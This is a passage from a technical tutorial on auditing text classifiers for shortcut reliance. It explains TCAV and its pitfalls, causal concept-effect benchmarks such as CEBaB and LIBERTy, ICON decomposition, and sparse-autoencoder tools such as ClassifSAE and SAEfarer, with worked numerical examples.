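6. Repeat the procedure with fresh random reviews, typically 500 times, and use a *t*-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5.

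If the gradient for one review is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards formality raises the review's positive score.

The last step is necessary because any set of texts produces a CAV, even a set chosen at random. But a score almost the same as 0.5 can easily pass the test. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the *t* value is about 4.5, which is highly significant. The runs also all use the same formal reviews, so they can't reveal a problem with those reviews.

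The auditor should therefore check what the CAV stands for. To do this, Kim and colleagues sorted images by their similarity to a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first. An auditor can sort reviews that she didn't use to build the CAV and read the top 20. If they are all long instead of formal, she needs better examples.

### A perfect score from a negligible effect

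TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives, so its score does not measure how strongly a concept affects the prediction. The table shows derivatives for three reviews in two imaginary classifiers.

| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Classifier B | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.67 |

Classifier A gets the perfect score, but a step of length 1 raises Review 1's probability of being positive only from 0.500 to 0.502, assuming the review starts with a logit of 0 and the derivative stays constant. In classifier B, the same step raises the probability to 0.95.

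TCAV scores computed at the last layer of BERT, a common choice, can only be 0 or 1. The class score there is *w_c* · *h* + *b_c*, so its derivative along *v* is *w_c* · *v* for every text. The derivative is therefore positive for all the reviews or for none of them. It can vary between texts only if there are nonlinear steps between the chosen layer and the output.

An auditor can get a more useful number by multiplying the average derivative by the typical distance between formal and casual reviews along the CAV. If the two groups lie 5 units apart, formality shifts the logit by about 0.07 in classifier A and by 10 in classifier B. This still extrapolates from the effect of tiny steps, but it distinguishes the two classifiers.

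### What changes when the input is text

The linear classifier needs vectors of equal length. Kim and colleagues could turn all of a layer's activations into one vector because their images all had the same size. Texts vary in length, so a BERT layer has 9 × 768 = 6,912 activations for a nine-token review and 153,600 for a 200-token review.

The auditor could pad all texts to the same length, but then the linear classifier learns separate weights for "regarding" as the fifth token and as the fiftieth. She could average over the tokens, which removes the dependence on position but dilutes local cues, since one actor's name in a 200-token review contributes only 1/200 of the average. Or she could use only the summary token, the special marker BERT puts before the text. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) did this for RoBERTa in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language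 Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*.

Using the summary token makes sense in the last layer, where the output depends only on that token. It is riskier in earlier layers, where information about a concept may still be in the representations of the words that express it. In the GPT-2 classifiers with planted actors' names, a CAV taken at the final token of an early layer would probably have missed the name, because the name affected that token only in the last layers.

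The examples of the concept also have to resemble real inputs. If the formal examples are complete letters and the random texts are tweets, the linear classifier can separate them by length or by the lack of hashtags, and the CAV will point towards letters rather than formality. Nejadgholi and colleagues had a related problem with linear classifiers. Their results depended so much on the choice of random texts that they couldn't reproduce them. They switched to a simpler CAV, the average activation of a few concept examples, which needs no random texts.

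This change affects how to read the TCAV scores. An average of five tweets includes whatever all tweets have in common, and most tweets are harmless. Moving towards an average of random tweets therefore tends to lower the score for abuse, so the random concepts in the study got a TCAV score of 0.00 instead of 0.5. A TCAV score of zero means that the step almost never raised the score for abuse, so it doesn't show that the concept had no effect. Each concept's score has to be compared with the scores of random concepts.

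### Explicit and implicit abuse

Nejadgholi and colleagues asked whether classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic could recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on Wikipedia comments and on general tweets, then tested them on two sets of pandemic tweets. Explicit tweets, whose abuse a reader could recognise without knowing about the pandemic, made up 8% of the hostile tweets sampled from the East-Asian Prejudice set and 85% of those sampled from the COVID-HATE set.

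They defined each concept with 100 tweets, built 1,000 CAVs, each from a random group of five of those tweets, and computed the derivatives for 2,000 random tweets. The table compares the TCAV scores with how well each classifier separates hostile tweets from others. The classifier in the last row was trained on the East-Asian Prejudice data itself.

| Training data | TCAV, explicit anti-Asian abuse | TCAV, implicit abuse (East-Asian Prejudice) | AUROC, mostly implicit test set | AUROC, mostly explicit test set |
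|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| General tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The two older classifiers responded to explicit abuse but not to implicit abuse, which fits their weaker results on the implicit test set. None of the classifiers responded to a neutral COVID-19 concept, so by this measure they did not use mentions of the pandemic as a shortcut to the abusive label. The match between the scores and accuracy is only suggestive because there were so few classifiers and test sets.

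The researchers then used the CAVs to select training data. They combined each new tweet with two explicit examples and recomputed the TCAV score. A tweet that lowered the score was probably not explicit abuse. Adding the 3,000 tweets with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia training data raised AUROC on the implicit test set from 0.64 to 0.81. Adding 4,000 tweets chosen for the classifier's low confidence raised it only to 0.69. The CAVs therefore contained information that the classifier's confidence did not.

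### Negative emotion as a false sign of abuse

A concept can be relevant to a label and still have too much influence. Abusive comments often contain words like "disgusting", but so do comments that condemn abuse. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a concept can be tied to a label across all inputs. It is sufficient if every text with the concept gets the label, and necessary if every text with the label contains the concept. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 texts, including 95 of the 100 that describe a group with negative emotion words. The concept is nearly sufficient for a flag, since 95% of the texts that contain it are flagged, but far from necessary, since only 9.5% of flagged texts contain it.

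The study measures only sufficiency. To test necessity, one would have to remove the concept from flagged texts and count how many flags remain.

The researchers examined three public RoBERTa classifiers, which they named after their training data: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval. They first used 280 test sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors. Half were hateful, such as a claim that a protected group is disgusting, and half objected to such claims. For every possible decision threshold from 0 to 1, they measured accuracy on these sentences, then calculated

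false sufficiency = 1 − area under the curve of accuracy against threshold.

A classifier that gives both kinds of sentence the same probabilities gets 50% right at every threshold and scores 0.5. A classifier that never flags anything also scores 0.5, so the score can only be interpreted alongside the predictions. Here, all three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds.

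The second test used TCAV and needed no labelled sentences. The researchers generated concept examples by combining seven protected groups with words for disgust and anger, in sentences of the form "women are …". Besides the usual TCAV score, they computed a magnitude, which is the sum of all positive derivatives divided by the number of texts. They used random tweets as the comparison.

| Classifier | False sufficiency | TCAV score, concept | TCAV score, random | Magnitude, concept | Magnitude, random |
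|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Jigsaw and TweetEval both have a perfect TCAV score, but only for TweetEval is the magnitude larger than for random tweets. This difference is correct, because TweetEval is the one that can't tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The random scores are 0.7, which is a reason not to use 0.5 as the baseline for text.

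Nejadgholi and colleagues repeated the comparison with four emotions and groups such as doctors and teachers. TweetEval again had the highest values on both measures, and they conclude that the TCAV measures lead to similar insights without the need to write test sentences. Their results support this only for TweetEval, the worst classifier. For all four emotions, Jigsaw had a lower false sufficiency than Civil Comments but a higher magnitude. Jigsaw's magnitude was highest for disgust (0.08), where its false sufficiency was lowest (also 0.08).

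One reason may be that magnitudes depend on the scale of a classifier's logits. Doubling all the weights in the output layer doubles the derivatives but changes no predicted labels if the threshold is a logit of zero. Dividing by the magnitude for random concepts removes this effect. The concept examples may also be a problem because they are very short sentences with the same structure. A CAV that separates them from tweets may partly represent short, simple sentences. A control concept with the same structure and neutral words, such as "women are tall", would show how much of the effect comes from the emotion.

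### The causal effect of a concept

To judge whether a concept score is right, one needs to know how much the concept really changes the prediction. Let *x* be a review in which the concept *C* has the value *c*, and let *x*′ be the same review rewritten so that only this value changes, to *c*′. The individual causal concept effect is

ICaCE(*x*, *c* → *c*′) = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*),

where *f* gives the classifier's output. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average over many such pairs. The first can serve as the right answer for a local explanation and the second for a global one.

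Comparing different reviews with and without a concept can also pick up the effects of other concepts that correlate with it. For example, if a classifier predicts one star, plus two if the food is good and one if the service is good, the effect of good food is two stars. But if 80% of reviews with good food and 20% of those with bad food mention good service, the average predictions for the two groups differ by 2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.6 stars, of which 0.6 comes from the service.

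### CEBaB's rewritten restaurant reviews

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed and everything else stayed the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. Starting from 2,299 reviews, they collected 15,089 texts. Five people checked the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

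These pairs can reveal over-reliance directly. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's predictions by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues consider BERT's effects well aligned with the real ones, but an auditor might want to know why service affects the classifier's predictions 45% more than it affects human ratings.

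The dataset's main purpose was to test explanation methods, each of which had to estimate the effect of an edit without seeing the edited text. The table gives their errors for BERT with five star ratings. The direction error is 0 if the estimated and actual effects point the same way across the five ratings, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. The size error compares only how large the effects are, and the overall error combines direction and size.

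| Method | Direction error | Size error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide credit between concepts. CausaLM and INLP estimate what the classifier would predict if its activations contained no information about the concept. S-Learner fits a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the labels of all four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise). To estimate how the prediction would change if the food were bad, Matching looks for another review with bad food and the same labels for the other three aspects, then takes the difference between the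 two predictions.

Matching had the lowest size error and nearly the lowest direction error, while S-Learner had the lowest overall error. TCAV was no better than a random guess at the direction, with a direction error between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM) and for predictions with two, three or five classes.

However, the comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage. Matching and S-Learner received the specific change to predict, while TCAV received only the aspect that would change. For a review that doesn't mention the food, TCAV therefore gives the same answer whether the edit adds praise or a complaint. Abraham and colleagues also used the derivatives for single reviews, not the share of derivatives that were positive, so they didn't test TCAV as a global explanation. Their results are a reason not to treat a directional derivative as an estimate of an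 edit's effect.

### Did the ranking hold?

CEBaB is limited to short reviews with four concepts, and its models are now old. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a successor with three datasets, about detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. It uses a causal model, which specifies how each concept depends on others and on chance, to produce values for the concepts. A language model then turns these values into a text, so people no longer need to rewrite texts. To get the counterfactual text, *LIBERTy* changes one concept, keeps all the random influences fixed, and generates the text again.

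They also add order-faithfulness, a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose changing a candidate's gender lowers the probability of "qualified" by 0.02 and removing her work experience lowers it by 0.30. An explanation has the right order for this class if its score for the second change is lower than its score for the first.

Matching methods again did best overall across five models, this time matching texts by the activations of a model fine-tuned on the same data. They beat representatives of several other families, including concept attribution, the family in which Toker and colleagues place TCAV. Even the best methods left a lot of room for improvement.

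The two benchmarks measure slightly different effects. An edit in CEBaB changes one concept and leaves the others alone, while a change in *LIBERTy* also affects every concept that depends on the changed one, so changing a candidate's education could also change their work experience. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on education itself needs edits like CEBaB's. The texts in *LIBERTy* are also synthetic, so the right answers are exact for these texts but may not hold for real CVs.

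### Correlated concepts

TCAV most often misleads when the auditor's concept tends to occur together with another one. Imagine activations with only two numbers, one for formality and one for praise, and a classifier whose logit is twice the praise. Formality has no effect. But the formal reviews that the auditor collected happen to be a little more favourable than the random ones, with average activations of (1, 0.3) compared with (0, 0). If the CAV points from one average to the other, then before scaling to length 1 the derivative is

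0 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

for every review. The TCAV score is 1.0, and fresh random reviews will confirm it because the imbalance is in the formal examples. An auditor would report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

The auditor can reduce this risk with better examples. Kim and colleagues describe relative CAVs, which separate two related concepts instead of separating one concept from random inputs. For text, she could use formal and casual versions of the same reviews. If the versions contain equal praise, their average activations differ only in formality, and the derivative in the example is zero. If they still differ along the praise axis, the classifier treats formal wording as praise, which is the reliance she was looking for. As with planted styles, she has to check that the rewriting changed nothing else.

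A concept can be confused with the label in the same way. A classifier that recognises good reviews by legitimate means will have different activations for formal and casual texts if formal reviews in the test set are usually good.

### ICON as a proposed remedy

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that testing concepts one at a time is the root of the problem. Their method considers all the named concepts and the true label together, and asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. It works as follows:

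1. Label every input in a test set for every concept, and add the true label as one more variable.
2. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the direction in the activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract both from the data and look for the next pair, until a new pair adds less than 1% of what the concepts and activations have in common.
3. Within each pair, start with the concept that has the largest weight and add the others one by one. Credit each concept only with the variation that the earlier ones did not explain.
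4. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs. The shares of all concepts, the share of the label and the unexplained remainder sum to 1.

Suppose that, within a single pair, praise alone explains 40% of the variation in a layer, formality alone explains 10%, and the two together explain 42%. Formality looks fairly important when tested separately. If praise has the larger weight, ICON attributes 40% to praise and 2% to formality, and leaves 58% unexplained.

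All the evidence so far comes from images and brain scans, not text. In the first experiment, Rane and colleagues generated simple images with 100 possible concepts, only 15 of which influenced the networks' activations. They measured error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. In the two hidden layers they examined, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. Linear probes measure how well one can predict a concept from the activations. When the researchers raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. The comparison with probes and TCAV is not entirely fair, because their scores aren't meant to be shares of variation.

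In the second experiment, which is closer to an audit, the researchers inserted the outline of a microscope lens into pictures of skin lesions and trained networks to detect melanoma. They tested a control model, trained without the lens, on images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens a share of less than 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's share rose to as much as 12% and the TCAV scores stayed high. For models trained with the shortcut, ICON's share for the lens at the output rose to 43% as the shortcut became more common. In another test, on a timestamp that no model had seen in training, TCAV's share varied between 0.5% and 11% when the test images changed slightly.

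A third experiment checked ICON's findings by retraining a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans. The original network was right 60.0% of the time, and ICON attributed most of its output to the person's sex. After the researchers balanced the training data by sex, accuracy fell to 53.3%, barely above chance.

The rule for dividing shared credit could also hide a real shortcut. If a name appears almost only in positive reviews, the true label may have the larger weight, and the rule would then credit the name's effect to the label. In the test that found the inserted lens, only 10% of the melanoma images contained it, so the lens and the label were easy to tell apart. An auditor should likewise use test texts in which the suspected shortcut and the label often occur separately. ICON also assumes that activations encode concepts linearly. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming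 its suggestions with separate tests.

For text, a simpler method than ICON may be enough. At the final output, where there is only one number to explain, a standard regression measure had an error of 0.14, compared with 0.15 for ICON. An auditor could label several hundred texts for all the concepts she suspects and fit a regression that predicts the classifier's logit from those labels, without access to the activations. S-Learner does much the same and was among the best methods on CEBaB, so there is some evidence that this works on text.

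None of these methods can score a concept that is missing from the auditor's list, but ICON can indicate that one may be missing. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, 30 concepts and the person's true age left about 22% of the variation in the output unexplained. The unexplained part may come from an unnamed concept or from a named one that the network encodes nonlinearly, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. To look for unnamed concepts, the auditor needs a method that starts from the activations instead of a list, such as a sparse autoencoder.

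## Discovering concepts with sparse autoencoders

After a sparse autoencoder has learned its features, the auditor names the concept each one represents by reading the texts that activate it. Researchers began to use the method on language models in 2023 and have since adapted it to text classifiers.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers call each of the 768 positions in a BERT activation a neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. This makes auditing harder than it would be if every neuron stood for one concept. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as its own direction in activation space, with directions that overlap.

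For example, suppose a layer with two neurons represents ratings by the direction (1, 0), praise by (−0.5, 0.87) and formality by (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts, and a value of −0.5 could mean either praise or formality. The two neurons together identify the concept if only one concept is present. Superposition therefore works best when each text contains few of the concepts that the network can represent.

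### How the autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a longer list *z* with one value per feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc), *ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

Here σ is a function that sets most values to zero, and training determines the weights *W* and constants *b*. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature.

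In the example with two neurons, the encoder can multiply the activation by each of the three directions and replace negative results with zero (ReLU). For a text with praise alone, the products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so *z* = (0, 1, 0) and the decoder returns the original activation exactly. For a text with both a rating and praise, the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The correct two features are active, but the rebuilt activation is half as long as it should be. Real layers have hundreds of neurons, so the directions can overlap much less.

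The basic version trains both parts to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α Σ*ᵢ* *zᵢ*.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the feature values, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations well from hundreds of active features that mean nothing to a reader. The penalty also shrinks the values of features that should be active. If a single feature with a value of 1 would give a perfect reconstruction, training minimises (1 − *z*)² + α*z* and settles on *z* = 1 − α/2, or 0.9 for α = 0.2.

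TopK autoencoders avoid this by keeping the *k* largest values and setting the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature. Researchers usually judge all of these autoencoders by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation.

### Layer, width, sparsity and training texts

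The concepts an auditor can find depend on the autoencoder's settings, including the layer it is trained on. Le Bail and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of two classifiers and found that those trained on earlier layers, which are further from the decision, generally preserved fewer of the classifier's labels. Early layers may still be useful for finding a word or a name before the network has mixed it with the rest of the text.

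The width, or number of features, ranges from twice the length of the activation in Le Bail and colleagues' work to 64 times that length in some studies of general language models. A wider autoencoder can include features for rarer cues, but it gives the auditor more to read and makes some of the failures described below worse. Raising *k*, the number of active features, improves the reconstruction but adds features to each explanation.

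An autoencoder can learn to represent a shortcut only if its training texts contain it. The classifier's own training data is one option. Le Bail and colleagues use this approach with datasets of 12,000 to 120,000 texts and process 10 million activations in total. With one activation per text, that is about 83 passes over the largest dataset and more than 800 over the smallest. They blame this repetition for features that became active in a large share of the texts.

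Finally, the auditor can train the autoencoder on the activations of all tokens or on one activation per text, such as BERT's summary marker. Token activations show where in a text a feature is active, but long texts activate many features. If a feature has a 1% chance of being active on each token, independently of the other tokens, it is active somewhere in 32% of 38-token news items and 87% of 200-token reviews. Using one activation per text avoids this and stays closer to the label, but the auditor then needs another method, such as integrated gradients, to find the words that activate a feature.

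### How a feature gets its name

With thousands of features, people usually leave the naming to a language model. A program collects the texts in which a feature has its highest values, often about 20, and asks the model what they have in common. It then tests the proposed name on other texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three such tests:

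- **Detection.** A language model reads the name and picks out the texts that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The model sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.
- **Simulation.** The model predicts the feature's value on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. This is the most expensive test.

Names often fail these tests. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters name 2,000 features per autoencoder, using 20 snippets per feature. The same model then matched a name to the correct snippet out of five 37% to 47% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A stronger model might have done better.

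Names based on a feature's highest values can also be too narrow. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a feature in a news classifier whose highest values all come from mentions of nuclear weapons. Its lower values occur on "troops", "attack" and other words related to international conflict. Another feature seems to stand for the Space Shuttle, but it is also weakly active on "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. An auditor should therefore read examples from the middle and bottom of a feature's range before accepting its name.

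Even a correct name describes only when the feature is active. It doesn't reveal whether the feature affects the label.

### ClassifSAE

An ordinary autoencoder tries to rebuild everything in an activation, including much that the classifier ignores. Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE to gather the information that matters for the label in a small group of features. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the training texts. For each text, store one activation and the predicted label. The activation comes from BERT's summary marker, or from the token just before the label in a language model.
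2. Train a TopK autoencoder with *k* = 10 on these activations.
3. At the same time, train a small linear classifier to predict the stored label from 20 of the autoencoder's features. This pushes information about the label into those 20 features, while the remaining features help with the reconstruction.
4. Penalise any feature that is active in more than 10% of the texts.

The last step uses batches of 500 texts, so each feature may be active in 50 of them for free. If a feature is active in 200, the penalty is the sum of its 150 smallest values. The full loss is

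0.01 · reconstruction loss + 1 · classification loss + 0.01 · activation penalty.

The linear classifier learns from the labels that the original classifier predicts rather than the true labels. These predictions are the right target for an audit because they include the original classifier's mistakes.

The researchers used four datasets: AG News (news items on four topics), IMDB film reviews, and two sets of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and the other for sentiment. For each dataset they prepared seven classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa, two Pythia models and GPT-J, and adapted Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the text.

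They compared ClassifSAE with four methods that also find concepts without examples from the user:

- **Independent component analysis (ICA)** splits the activations into components that are as statistically independent as possible. All of its components are active in every text.
- **ConceptSHAP** looks for directions from which the classifier's predictions can be recovered. Extra terms in its loss pull each direction towards a few similar texts and keep the directions apart.
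- **HI-Concept** builds on ConceptSHAP. During training, it switches off random groups of concepts and rewards directions whose removal changes the predictions.
- **A plain TopK autoencoder** learns without labels. A regression then selects the features that best predict the classifier's output.

Every method had to produce 20 concepts.

### How ClassifSAE compares with the other methods

The first measure, recovery accuracy, is the share of texts whose label stays the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. The second is the share of labels that change when one concept is switched off, measured only on texts where that concept was active. This restriction matters for rare concepts. If a concept is active in 1% of texts and switching it off changes half of their labels, its effect is 50% by this measure but 0.5% over the whole dataset.

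To measure readability, Le Bail and colleagues introduce ConceptSim. They use a separate language model to turn each text into a vector *e*, then average the similarity of all pairs among the *N* texts that activate a concept:

ConceptSim = [2 / (*N*(*N* − 1))] · Σ cos(*e_i*, *e_j*).

They standardise the result, so 0 means the texts are no more alike than random pairs from the dataset, and 0.4 means they are 0.4 standard deviations more alike. The table gives averages over the four datasets, first for BERT and then for Llama.

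| Method | Labels preserved | Labels changed by switching off a concept | ConceptSim | Texts that activate a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% / 93.6% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 0.01 / 0.04 | 100% / 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% / 89.2% | 6.6% / 2.4% | 0.25 / 0.39 | 38% / 25% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% / 98.3% | 29.7% / 7.3% | 0.18 / 0.10 | 39% / 61% |
| Plain TopK autoencoder | 97.4% / 88.9% | 2.0% / 16.0% | 0.31 / 0.07 | 20% / 42% |
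| ClassifSAE | 97.7% / 96.4% | 9.9% / 17.6% | 0.45 / 0.37 | 10% / 10% |

ClassifSAE gives the shortest explanations. It uses 20 concepts, each active in about 10% of texts, so a typical prediction involves two of them, compared with about 12 for HI-Concept on Llama. The texts that activate each ClassifSAE concept are also more similar to each other than those for most other methods. HI-Concept is trained to find concepts with large effects, and its concepts usually have larger effects than ClassifSAE's, but ClassifSAE's are larger on Llama. Across all seven classifiers, ClassifSAE's effects rank first once, second five times and third once.

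Le Bail and colleagues claim that ClassifSAE has the highest ConceptSim for every combination of model and dataset, but in their detailed results another method scores higher in 6 of the 28 combinations. Three of these are on IMDB, where no method does much better than ICA. On Llama, ConceptSHAP has a slightly higher average score than ClassifSAE. All results come from a single random seed, so small differences may not be reliable.

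ConceptSim is also a questionable measure for finding shortcuts. Two reviews that both contain "7/10" may have nothing else in common, so a feature that responds perfectly to this rating would get a low score, and a feature for war films would get a higher one. The average over concepts also weights each concept by its number of text pairs, so the quality of a rare feature hardly affects the result. On the 7,600 test items of AG News, a feature active in 10% of them contributes 288,420 pairs, while a feature active in 0.3% contributes 253.

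Recovery accuracy can also be high when ClassifSAE misses a rare shortcut. If ClassifSAE preserves 96.4% of Llama's labels, the texts affected by a shortcut that changes 0.3% of labels could easily all be among the 3.6% whose labels it doesn't preserve.

The additions to the plain autoencoder seem to work as intended. In tests on Pythia-1B and AG News, the joint classifier increased the effect of switching off a concept, and the limit on activation rates increased ConceptSim. ClassifSAE is also fast to train. On AG News with Llama, it took 14 minutes, while ConceptSHAP took 46 and HI-Concept took 84 because both repeatedly run the classifier's later layers during training.

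An auditor might use ClassifSAE to investigate a classifier's mistake. In one example, a Pythia classifier labelled a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as "World" instead of "Sports". ClassifSAE found two active features for sports and one, with a high value, for world news. Integrated gradients traced the world news feature to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that this feature caused the mistake, probably because the agency's name appears so often in world news. The name is a plausible shortcut, but they don't report whether deleting it changes the label.

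### SAEfarer: ranking features by predictions and errors

ClassifSAE forces the relevant information into 20 features. SAEfarer, a tool by Kerrigan and colleagues, keeps a large set of features and helps the user search it. They use it with a BERT classifier trained on AG News. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight times the length of BERT's activations, and 8 of them can be active for each token.

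A text counts as active for a feature if at least one of its tokens activates the feature. For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix, which is a table of predicted labels against true labels, from the active texts alone. The user then chooses a predicted label *p* and a true label *t*, and the tool ranks the features by

(active texts with predicted label *p* and true label *t*) / (all active texts).

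Either label can also be "any" or "different". With "Sports" as the predicted label and "any" as the true label, the ranking finds features associated with sports predictions. With "World" as the predicted label and "different" as the true label, it finds features associated with wrong "World" predictions. The second search is more useful for finding shortcuts, because a legitimate cue for world news would rarely appear among these mistakes. A feature for "(AFP) AFP" could appear there if the agency's name also led this classifier to predict "World" wrongly.

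Clicking on a feature shows the snippets that activate it most and a plot of its value against the predicted probability of each class. Users can also type in a text to see whether it activates the feature. The paper's examples include features for the first number in a sports score, Nintendo consoles and emotions in financial news.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool with five PhD students who work on interpreting or explaining machine learning. Each session lasted two hours, including 30 minutes of free exploration of the news classifier. The students found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". They also reported several problems:

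- The snippets were too short. When a feature had a high error rate, the students couldn't always tell whether the classifier or the "true" label was wrong.
- The tool shows one feature at a time, but most students wanted to see all the features active in a text. One also wanted groups of features that go with errors when they are active together.
- Some features had no clear meaning, or didn't respond as expected to new texts. One student thought that the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool.

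The pilot measured whether people could use SAEfarer and whether they liked it. Nobody had planted a shortcut, so the results don't show how often users would find one. The students already knew about sparse autoencoders, and other auditors may need more help.

### Ranking two features by hand

Suppose feature A is active in 200 texts, of which the classifier labels 180 "Sports". Feature B is active in only two texts, both labelled "Sports". SAEfarer's formula gives

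A: 180 / 200 = 90%, B: 2 / 2 = 100%,

so B ranks first, although there is far more evidence for A. AG News has four classes of equal size, and an accurate classifier assigns about a quarter of the texts to each. As with word counts, rare features can get a perfect score by luck: a feature with no connection to sport has a 1 in 16 chance of doing so on two texts.

A better ranking uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the share. For a share *q* from *n* texts, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is

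[*q* + *u*²/(2*n*) − *u*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *u*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *u*²/*n*), with *u* = 1.96.

This gives 85% for A and 34% for B, so A moves to the top. The auditor should compare both numbers with the 25% expected by chance. B's lower end is only slightly above that, so she can look for more texts that activate B before deciding whether to drop it.

She should also note how much of the class a feature covers. The classifier predicts sports for about 1,900 of the 7,600 test texts, and A is active in 180 of those, or 9.5%. A narrow cue typically has a high share and low coverage.

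None of these numbers shows that the classifier uses feature A. Like word counts, the rankings measure association, not cause, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. They can badly mislead in BERT's last layer, where the label depends only on the summary marker. A feature that is active only on other tokens in that layer can rank first without affecting the label. To establish an effect, the auditor has to switch the feature off or edit the text.

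The ranking also ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a weak activation on "shuttled" counts as much as a strong one on "space shuttle". Counting only texts where the activation exceeds a minimum value would reduce this noise.

### Dead, split and absorbed features

Some features, called dead features, stop activating early in training and never recover. They are easy to recognise because no test text activates them, and they do little harm beyond wasting space. A common remedy adds a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, treat a feature as dead after more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens without activity. By that rule, a feature for a cue that occurs less than once in about 160,000 tokens could count as dead, so an auditor looking for very rare cues may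 want a longer limit.

Splitting occurs when several narrow features replace a general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. Splitting becomes more common as the autoencoder gets wider. In an audit, a classifier's reliance on ratings might appear as separate features for "7/10", "8/10" and "9/10", each too rare to rank highly. Before ranking the features, the auditor can look for ones with similar directions or names and combine their texts.

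Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general feature stops responding to some of its examples because a more specific feature responds to them instead. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a feature for women's names that responds to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", which has its own feature.

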